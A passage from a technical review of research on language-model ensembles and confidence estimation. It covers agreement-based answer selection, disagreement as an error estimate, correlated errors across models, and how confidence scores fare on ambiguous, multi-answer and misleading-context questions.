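| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over a majority vote are consistent but small, and on MMLU the best single model still does better. A user without labels would not know which model is best, but could often guess from other benchmarks.

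Rozza and colleagues compared these estimates with their jury on the multiple-choice questions, using one answer per model. OW-L scored 71.3%, OW-I 71.6% and the jury 72.4%, but these differences could be due to chance. OW-L and OW-I ranked the nine models almost perfectly by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 0.14 for OW-L and 0.10 for OW-I. Shared errors would cause such overestimates, because both methods treat all agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy.

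### Choosing among candidate solutions

Developers can also use agreement between models to choose among several solutions from a single model. They often train *verifiers* to do this instead. An outcome reward model scores a complete solution and a process reward model scores each step, and both learn from labelled examples. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) tested whether agreement, which needs no such training, could replace these verifiers.

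Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The system returned the candidate whose final answer matched the most of these solutions, and it broke ties in favor of the most common answer among the 12. The table shows how often each method picked a correct candidate, with an oracle as the upper limit.

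| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B scores its own candidates | 93.2% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| Process reward model, 72 billion parameters | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| Outcome reward model, 72 billion parameters | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Agreement with the three other models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
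| Oracle | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

Agreement matched or beat all four trained verifiers in the study, including two smaller ones not shown in the table. Its lead over the strongest verifier on each test is within the margin of error. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the difference between 40.0% and 36.7% is one problem.

Part of the advantage comes from the three extra solvers, which add new solutions that may be better than the ones a verifier would be judging. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates, its most common answer was right on 63.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, more than any method could get from Qwen's candidates. Even so, agreement with other models raised DeepSeek's score on that test to 83.3%.

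Liu also compared panels of different models with repeated samples from each of the same models, which kept the members' average accuracy equal. On AIME 2024, the mixed panels' most common answer was right 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more often, but their agreement was a worse guide to whether that answer was right, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower than for repeated samples. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, there was almost no difference in how often the most common answer was right.

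Weighting these votes by each model's measured accuracy changed the results by at most 1.1 points. Rozza and colleagues gained much more from weighting because their models' accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%. Weighting makes little difference when the models are similarly accurate.

Liu's formula for the limits of the method uses three measurements: the models' average accuracy $a$, the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, and the chance $s$ that a wrong model gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. The probability that all $M$ models agree on a wrong answer is

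$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac1\rho-1.$$

The product is the probability that all the models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then give the same answer. For four models that are each right 70% of the time, the product is 0.8% if their errors are independent and 12.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, they agree on a wrong answer 0.8% of the time if $s$ is 0.5 and 8.1% of the time if $s$ is 0.9.

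The formula assumes that question difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and that each question has only one wrong answer that models tend to choose. The second assumption failed on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. The formula predicted unanimous errors on 41% of questions, but they occurred on only 14%. Allowing for several likely wrong answers, each with its own measured probability, lowered the prediction to 15.5%. This version also predicted the accuracy of the most common answer to within 2.8 points on average across seven tests.

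Choosing an answer by agreement requires no labels, but the formula does, because all its inputs depend on knowing which answers are wrong. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled questions are enough. These labels are useful if the system may abstain, because the accuracy of unanimous answers varies widely across benchmarks. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.

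### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Sometimes the aim is to estimate a model's accuracy on new questions rather than to answer a particular one. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found a simple way to do this for image classifiers. They trained two copies of a network on the same images, changing only random details such as the starting values or the order of the images. The share of new images on which the copies disagreed was close to the share that each got wrong.

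In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the copies had an error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images when only their starting values differed. When their training images differed too, the error rate was 33.6% and the disagreement rate was 34.8%. The two rates do not have to match, since two copies that are each wrong on a third of the images could disagree on none of them or on two thirds.

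The researchers proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the *ensemble* of all possible copies is calibrated. The ensemble's confidence in a category is the share of copies that choose it. For example, if 80% of copies call an image a cat and 20% call it a dog, two random copies disagree on it with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of such images show cats and 20% show dogs. A random copy is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The two rates are equal at every other level of confidence for the same reason.

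Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this reasoning is circular in practice. The estimate is meant for new data without labels, but checking that the ensemble is calibrated on that data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the note.

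Assuming that calibration carries over from older data is risky too. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and was worse still on a test set that included images from another source. The assumption is therefore weakest on the kinds of data where an error estimate would be most useful. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement can be a useful warning even when it doesn't equal the error rate.

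The theorem also covers two samples from one language model, as long as the shares of its sampled answers are calibrated. Without that condition, the estimate can fail badly. On GPQA, two random samples from GPT-4.1 would have disagreed at most about 22% of the time, but the model's most common answer was wrong on 52% of the questions.

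## Errors that different models share

A second model can catch a mistake that the first repeats in every sample, unless it makes the same mistake. In that case the two models agree, just as they would on a right answer. How often this happens depends on each model's error rate and on how much their errors overlap.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

Suppose two models judge a set of false claims. They wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call the share that both models accept *false agreement*:

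$$\mathrm{FA}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The product $p_1p_2$ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the other term is the extra overlap from correlation. False agreement cannot exceed the smaller error rate, because the more accurate model accepts no more false claims than that. For error rates of 10% and 5%, the product is 0.5% and the square root is 6.5%:

| Correlation | Both accept the false claim | Errors of the better model that disagreement exposes |
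|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

Shared errors can be ten times as common in one pair of models as in another pair with the same accuracies. The correlation between two models' errors cannot reach 1 if their error rates differ.

When a claim is either true or false, two models that are both wrong always agree. With more options, they can both be wrong and still disagree, so their accuracy on agreed answers also depends on how often their wrong answers match. In the earlier example with four options, two independent models that were each right 70% of the time were right on 94% of the answers they agreed on. When both were wrong, their answers matched a third of the time. If that match rate rises to 60%, accuracy on agreed answers falls to 90%. If the errors also have a correlation of 0.4, it falls to 85%.

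### How often wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It uses multiple-choice exam questions from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, usually 10 |
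| Agreement when both models are wrong | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.33 | 0.13 |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. The study's regression predicts that two Helm models from different companies, both of average accuracy, agree on about 60% of the questions that both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rises to about 74%. Being from the same company adds only 2 percentage points to the rate on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where a shared architecture adds 8.

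This does not necessarily mean that models become more alike as they improve. An accurate model makes few errors, and those may be mostly on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not adjust for such differences between questions.

Models from different companies can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models got grades that were too high, because errors they shared with that model counted as correct.

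### The number of independent votes in a panel

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this overlap as a number of votes. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences on whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

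For $k$ models whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.18.$$

With a correlation of 0.391, the average of nine models' votes varies from question to question as much as the average of 2.18 independent votes. Five such models are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and adding more models could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

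The majority vote of a panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the panel's best member. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. All nine models gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels, or 9.1%, were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of those labels would have been wrong. Agreement was still informative, because the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the time when at least one disagreed.

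Some of the correlation must come from items that are hard for every model. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This lowered the average correlation to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of it. But the items that confuse models may not be the ones that people disagree about, so shared difficulty could matter more than the test suggests. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be reasonable minority readings. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, better but still far from nine.

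Choosing only the best model from each of seven developers did not help. Together, these models were worth 1.93 independent votes. Seven models with the original correlation would be worth 2.09, so the decline came partly from having fewer models and partly from a higher correlation among the best ones. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

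Weighting the votes did not help much either. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates the models' reliability without labels, scored 70.7%, below the plain majority. Weights based on measured accuracy scored 72.2%. As in the earlier comparison of similarly accurate models, weighting could make little difference because all nine accuracies were between 64% and 72%.

A majority vote can be much less accurate than the best model when the models differ in accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions without access to outside sources. The majority scored 0.843, which beat 11 of the models but fell below the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. The researchers attribute this to correlated errors, since the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal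 accuracy probably contributed too, because the vote of the weakest model, which scored 0.577, counted as much as the vote of the strongest.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if all 15 had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7%. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the group "knows" the answer and voting fails to recover it.

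### Questions that every model gets wrong

A system that returns one of its models' answers can be right only if at least one model is right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of questions that every model gets wrong $\beta$. The system's accuracy is therefore at most $1-\beta$. This limit applies to voting, cascades and *routers*, which choose a model for each question. It does not apply to a system that uses the models' answers to write a new one.

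The study tested 67 models from 21 developers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. No model solved 17 (5.2%) of the 330 problems that all of them attempted. A method that picks from their answers could therefore score at most 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

Correlations between pairs of models cannot reveal this ceiling. Suppose three models are each wrong on 50 of 100 questions, and compare two ways their errors could fall:

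| Number of questions | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 0 | 25 |
| Exactly one model wrong | 75 | 0 |
| Exactly two models wrong | 0 | 75 |
| All three models wrong | 25 | 0 |

If the 75 questions divide evenly among the models in case A and among the pairs in case B, any two models are both wrong on 25 questions. Their errors are therefore uncorrelated in both cases, but the ceiling is 75% in case A and 100% in case B.

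A statistical model fitted to pairwise correlations overestimated the ceiling. It predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the actual rate. The gap grew as Chen added models. A small group of problems that no model solves would produce this pattern, because adding models makes other joint failures rarer but leaves those problems unsolved.

The format of a question also affects how often every model fails. On each of 130 multiple-choice GPQA science questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. When 79 of these questions were asked without the options, every model tested failed on 10 of them (12.7%). With so many models and only four options, at least one model is almost certain to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer.

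Even when one model has the right answer, it may be hard to tell which model it is. In a test with 15 models, the best of four routers achieved about 9% of the possible gain over the best single model, which was statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

### A lower bound that needs no labels

Measuring shared errors normally requires questions with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some exist without them. They pair each claim with a complement so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim puts 61 below 72 and the other puts it above. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody has checked which claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens, the *consistency floor*, is a lower bound on false agreement:

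$$\Pr(\text{both models accept both claims})\le \mathrm{FA}.$$

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In six of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. Those six can be counted without labels, because one claim in each pair must be false, so false agreement is known to be at least 6%.

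In the other four pairs, the models accept, for example, that 61 is larger than 72 and reject that it is smaller. These verdicts, called a *shared flip*, are consistent and would be correct if "true" and "false" were swapped. Analyzing the verdicts alone cannot distinguish a shared flip from correct answers. A low floor can therefore mean that the models share few errors or that their shared errors are consistent.

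The researchers tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, entailment and film reviews. For each model, they recorded its preference for "Yes" or "No" in the text output and trained linear probes to judge the same claims from its internal activations. For every dataset except the one on misconceptions, they could build complements without labels.

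Before any adjustment, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the false agreement between text outputs, depending on the dataset. But many models said "Yes" too readily, which produces obvious contradictions. After the researchers adjusted the outputs to accept claims as often as the probes did, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement between outputs, compared with 5% to 77% for probes. On reading comprehension, 73% of the false agreements for one kind of probe involved shared flips, but the floor accounted for only 5%. So the floor is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves, even if they are often wrong.

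Shared errors were common on some tasks. On reading comprehension, entailment and film reviews, a claim accepted by both models' adjusted outputs was false in 8% to 37% of cases for a typical pair, depending on the dataset. The floor on this rate was only 2% to 11%. The Dawid-Skene method could not replace the floor, because it treats a shared error as evidence that both models are right. As a result, its estimated error rates for most pairs of models on film reviews were too low to be compatible with the measured false agreement.

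### Reading activations and mixing model families

Different models might write the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, in which case probes would share fewer errors than text outputs. They did share fewer, but mainly because they were more accurate:

| Share of false claims | Text outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
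| Total false agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

The correlation between errors was 0.25 for the outputs and 0.28 for the probes, so the probes' errors were no more independent. The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on labelled claims, while the outputs were produced without that training.

Pairing models from different families made a small difference. With the probes in the table, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two less accurate models caused that increase. Each was the only member of its family, so it appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, the rate was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs.

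The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs in the study, so a model's family is a poor predictor of how many errors it will share with another model.

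The researchers also trained a detector to find the shared errors among the claims that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on datasets it had trained on but averaged only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones, depending on the kind of probe, and for some pairs the ranking was worse than chance. The detector used both models' activations, but a version that used only one model's did just as well. An ordinary probe trained to separate true claims from false ones did better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on familiar datasets. The confidence of the less certain probe was also a useful signal, with an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77, and it needed no further labels. Shared errors therefore seem to be detectable in each model separately, and a more accurate probe finds them better than a comparison of two models does.

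### Why few self-consistent errors recur in another model

Tan and colleagues seem to have found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made in every sample. However, the 9.6% is out of all those errors, including ones on questions that Llama got right, whereas the 60% on Helm is out of only the questions that both models got wrong. Llama would repeat 9.6% of the errors if, for example, it got 32% of these questions wrong and consistently gave Qwen's wrong answer on 30% of those.

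Kim and colleagues also report that two typical models gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them missed. For two equally accurate Helm models, this implies that when one is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer about a third of the time.

That is still well above 9.6%, but other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Llama was five times as large as Qwen and probably knew many of the facts that Qwen lacked. The questions in Tan and colleagues' study had no answer options, so there were many more ways to be wrong. Tan and colleagues also required Llama to give the same wrong answer in every sample. Their result shows that a stronger model can often correct a weaker one's persistent errors, but two equally strong models might not correct each other as often.

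### What might cause the overlap

Shared training data is a natural explanation, because most developers train on much of the same public internet, including its misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) proposes this along with similar preference training and similar architectures. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. However, it calculates each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, and this alone creates a correlation because the outcome is the same for all three models. If half of the events happen and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, the errors would have a correlation of 0.8 even if the forecasts were unrelated to each other and to the outcomes.

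Shared training methods probably explain part of the overlap, since models with the same developer or architecture agree on more errors. But Hugging Face models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures still gave the same wrong answer 40% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Most of the overlap therefore has other causes, such as shared training data or the questions themselves. The most direct test would be to train models on deliberately different data, which none of these studies did.

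Tempting wrong options can lead unrelated models to make the same mistake. In *ADAGE* (2026), a multilingual test based on proverbs, wrong options designed as near-matches attracted 34% of the errors in Arabic, compared with 27% for options from an unrelated group. In Amharic, where the models were close to guessing, the most popular wrong option attracted over half of the wrong answers. Chance alone could produce much of that agreement, because if ten models chose among three wrong options at random, the most popular one would attract 49% of their answers on average.

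The Colombian law questions show that shared errors can depend heavily on the test itself. Of the five questions that every model missed, two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and one referred to a document that the models did not receive. The researchers classed the other two as ambiguous or a matter of contested doctrine. Another question, which only one model got right, had a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)".

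Faulty answer keys account for a larger share of a model's apparent errors as models improve. If 2 of 100 questions have the wrong key, a model that gives the true answer to both is marked wrong twice. Those two make up 4% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 50%, but 40% for one that scores 95%. Two strong models will also agree on these questions, so their correct answers look like shared errors. Faulty keys could contribute to the higher overlap among accurate models on Helm, and may explain some of the errors that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models on GPQA. They cannot be the whole explanation, because Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 for outputs and 0.36 for probes on simple, carefully checked facts.

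### When a second model still helps

A second model can be useful even when its errors overlap with those of the first. Across the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the other probe rejected about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate probe accepted. Sending disagreements to a person would catch those errors, but the person would also have to review some claims that the more accurate probe had judged correctly.

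Models that vote together need to be similarly accurate. Chen formed every possible panel of three from 15 models. On MMLU-Pro, the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member. When the panels came from six models of similar accuracy, a majority of three was about 2.7 points more accurate than a majority of three samples from the best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated samples. On MATH-500, where the correlation between the different models' errors was 0.59, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

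The models should also answer before they see each other's replies. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, simulated discussions based on the measured behaviour of eight small models. In four cases, the group became confident in false claims. Agreement reached through discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same level of agreement between separate answers.

The most reliable way to choose a second model is to test it with the first on labelled questions like those the system will face. The test should measure each model's accuracy and how often both give the same wrong answer. A small test can miss rare shared errors. If none appear in 130 questions, the true rate could still be almost 3%.

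## Questions on which confidence and agreement mislead

Some questions can lead even a well-chosen pair of models to agree on a wrong answer, or to disagree when both are right. Because some questions produce low scores for right answers and others produce high scores for wrong ones, no single correction to the scores can fix both.

### Questions with several right answers

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two questions on which 18 of a model's 20 samples are right. The first, "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol for headaches?", has one right answer, so all 18 correct samples say acetaminophen, which gives it a 0.9 share of the samples. The second, "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?", has several right answers. Six samples say acetaminophen and 12 say ibuprofen,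 so their shares are only 0.3 and 0.6.

To measure this effect, the researchers built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. The questions follow templates such as "Name one person who received this award between these years". A wider range of years adds right answers without changing the kind of knowledge needed. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's results in percent.

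| Number of right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

As the number of right answers per question rose, accuracy went up and all three scores went down. Agreement went from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. The other two scores started far above accuracy, so the same trend brought them closer to it.

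Agreement fell by 15 points in the 70-billion-parameter model but by less than 6 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Larger models know more of the right answers to a question and alternate among them, which can lower agreement.

As a fix, Wang and colleagues propose *semantic confidence aggregation*, which adds up the token probabilities of the sampled answers instead of scoring only the most common one. If a model gives ibuprofen a probability of 0.6 and acetaminophen 0.3, the total is 0.9. If it has learned no suitable drug and its samples are ten different names with a probability of 0.03 each, the total is 0.3. The method requires token probabilities but no labelled questions.

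On a mixture of all four question types, the new score had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for agreement. On single-answer questions alone, both had an AUROC of about 0.80. The new score therefore recovers only part of the AUROC that agreement loses on the mixture. One reason may be that a model that gives a right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong answer 0.3 also gets a total of 0.9.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved that no score computed only from the model's answer probabilities can fully solve this problem. They measure a model's lack of knowledge by how far its probabilities $p$ are from the true distribution of answers $p^*$:

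$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\Vert p)=\sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. The distance between the model's distribution and the true one is 0 if both answers are right and equally common, but ln 2, or about 0.69, if only one is right. Any score based only on the model's probabilities is the same in both cases. This ambiguity disappears when questions have a single right answer, because any probability the model gives to other answers is taken from the right one.

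In Tomov and colleagues' experiments on questions with several answers, existing scores did little better than chance. The scores looked much better in the MACE results, which used a different standard. Tomov and colleagues judged a model by its distance from $p^*$, which they estimated from how often facts appear together in text. For the three components of the fire triangle, this gave heat 35%, fuel 36% and oxygen 29%. A model that always answers "heat" when asked for one component is always right but infinitely far from that distribution. The MACE results are more relevant for a system that has to return just one acceptable answer.

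*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 scores on 539 sets of matched questions, judging each answer as right or wrong. It rates each score by a ratio that is 0 if a system discards answers at random and 1 if it discards the wrong ones first. Averaged over five models, the ratio for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 on single-answer questions to 0.43 on questions with several right answers. The ratio for stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26, although stated confidence remained competitive for GPT-4.1.

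### Ambiguous questions

A model can be unsure what a question means or unsure of the answer once the meaning is clear. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, call the first *denotational uncertainty* and the second *epistemic uncertainty*. If $d$ is a possible meaning of question $q$, the probability of answer $a$ combines the two:

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_d P(a\mid d)\,P(d\mid q).$$

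When a question is ambiguous, agreement among a model's samples reflects doubt about the meaning as well as the answer only if the samples use different meanings. Suppose half the people who ask a question intend one meaning and half intend another. A model assumes the first meaning in 95% of its samples and answers correctly for the assumed meaning 90% of the time. Its most common answer has a share of about 0.86, but only half the people want that answer. If the model had used each meaning in half its samples, the share would have been 0.45, a much better warning.

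Cole and colleagues had PaLM, an older Google model, state its interpretation of a question before answering. Asked where "the new fallout game" takes place, a model could specify Fallout 76 and answer "Appalachia". They compared two confidence scores: the probability of the generated text, and agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the model's answer at temperature zero. On clear questions, the two scores predicted correctness almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.84 for probability and 0.83 for agreement. On AmbigQA, a dataset with many ambiguous questions, probability fell to 0.73 while agreement stayed at 0.82. Using agreement, the system could answer 26% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 17% using probability.

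*Why Don't You Know?* seems to contradict this. It tested models on clear questions from which key details had been removed until no interpretation was more likely than another. The models almost never asked for clarification, and their scores indicated less doubt about these questions than about clear questions they got wrong. Mixing clear and ambiguous questions lowered semantic entropy's ratio from 0.59 to 0.44. In a limited test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, scores also became less useful when questions were ambiguous or had several answers.

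The two papers conflict mostly because they defined a right answer differently. Cole and colleagues accepted an answer that fit any listed meaning. *Why Don't You Know?* counted every direct answer to an ambiguous question as an error, because the model should have asked what the person meant. Agreement can therefore help find an answer that fits some reasonable meaning, but it is a poor guide to whether the model has understood the person.

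A model could ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, but ambiguity is hard to detect. The best method Cole and colleagues tried was right 58% of the time, on a set of questions where always answering "ambiguous" would have been right 53% of the time. They suggest that nearly every question is ambiguous out of context. Someone who asks "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually wants to know the country, but a fan in the host country may want to know the cities.

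Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked models to list every plausible answer to a question. For "Who is the original artist of sound of silence?", "Dami Im" and "Simon & Garfunkel" might both appear in many of the lists, while mistakes would appear in only a few. A random forest used these frequencies to judge whether the question was ambiguous. With Llama-2-70B, it was right 62% to 71% of the time on three datasets, while asking the model directly was about as accurate as guessing. On one of the datasets, ASQA, the published precision and recall imply that about 57% of the questions were ambiguous. Always answering "ambiguous" would have been right that often, so the forest's 65% is a smaller gain than it looks.

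*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that modelling ambiguity separately makes it easier to predict errors on both clear and ambiguous questions. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) estimates how much each part of a question contributes to the uncertainty and uses this to guide clarification. Ambiguous questions tended to get higher uncertainty scores than clear ones, but how well the scores separated them varied between models.

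### Changes in wording or meaning

A confidence score should stay the same when only the wording changes and should usually change when the answer's meaning changes. A score can be well calibrated on average without doing either. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated score based only on how hard each question is. The score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, yet it assigned equal confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

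The researchers then tested ten real scores on 11 models. They asked each question with ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the scores for answers with the same meaning. Separately, they sampled ten answers to each question and measured *sensitivity*, or how much more the scores differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The table shows averages for school science questions.

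| Score | ECE | Standard deviation across instructions | Sensitivity to meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| P(IK), the predicted chance of knowing the answer | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Probe that reads the answer | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Most scores changed little when the instruction changed, but a more common problem was that they also changed little when the meaning of the answer changed. P(IK) had one of the lowest calibration errors, but its sensitivity to the answer's meaning was zero because it is computed before the model answers. It can help a system decide whether to attempt a question, but not which of two answers to return.

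High sensitivity is not enough either, because sensitivity does not measure whether the right answer gets the higher score. In the simulation, random scores had a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as P(True) in the table. Xia and colleagues left out agreement among samples because their tests already compare several answers.

Small changes in a confidence score matter most near a decision threshold. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to rate their confidence in fixed answers to 99 trivia questions. Rewording the request, or asking for the chance that the answer was wrong, changed the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. With a threshold of 0.8, this reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer. A system should therefore keep using the confidence prompt that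 was used to set its threshold. For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options reveals answers that depend on the order of the options.

### Misleading context

When a model's sampled answers agree on a question asked alone, that agreement may be a poor predictor of its answer when the prompt also includes a document or messages from other models. The added text is the same for every sample, so a misleading passage can change all the answers at once.

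In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after other agents favoured that answer.

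The researchers suspected that a fact is more secure if the model also knows related facts. For 2,000 facts, they wrote an average of about eight *neighbour* questions each, covering things such as prerequisites and consequences. Their score, *neighbour-consistency belief*, is

$$S=\hat p_0\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p_i\right)^{1/m},$$

where $\hat p_0$ is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly and $\hat p_i$ is the same share for neighbour $i$. If the model always answers the original question correctly but gets three neighbours right 90%, 80% and 30% of the time, the score is 0.6. Self-consistency on the original question would be 1.

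The main experiments compared facts in the top and bottom 35% by this score. All the models had answered the original questions almost perfectly. The table shows their accuracy after they read misleading messages from other agents, and again after the researchers asked them to reconsider.

| Model | Low score | High score | Low score, reconsidered | High score, reconsidered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
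| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
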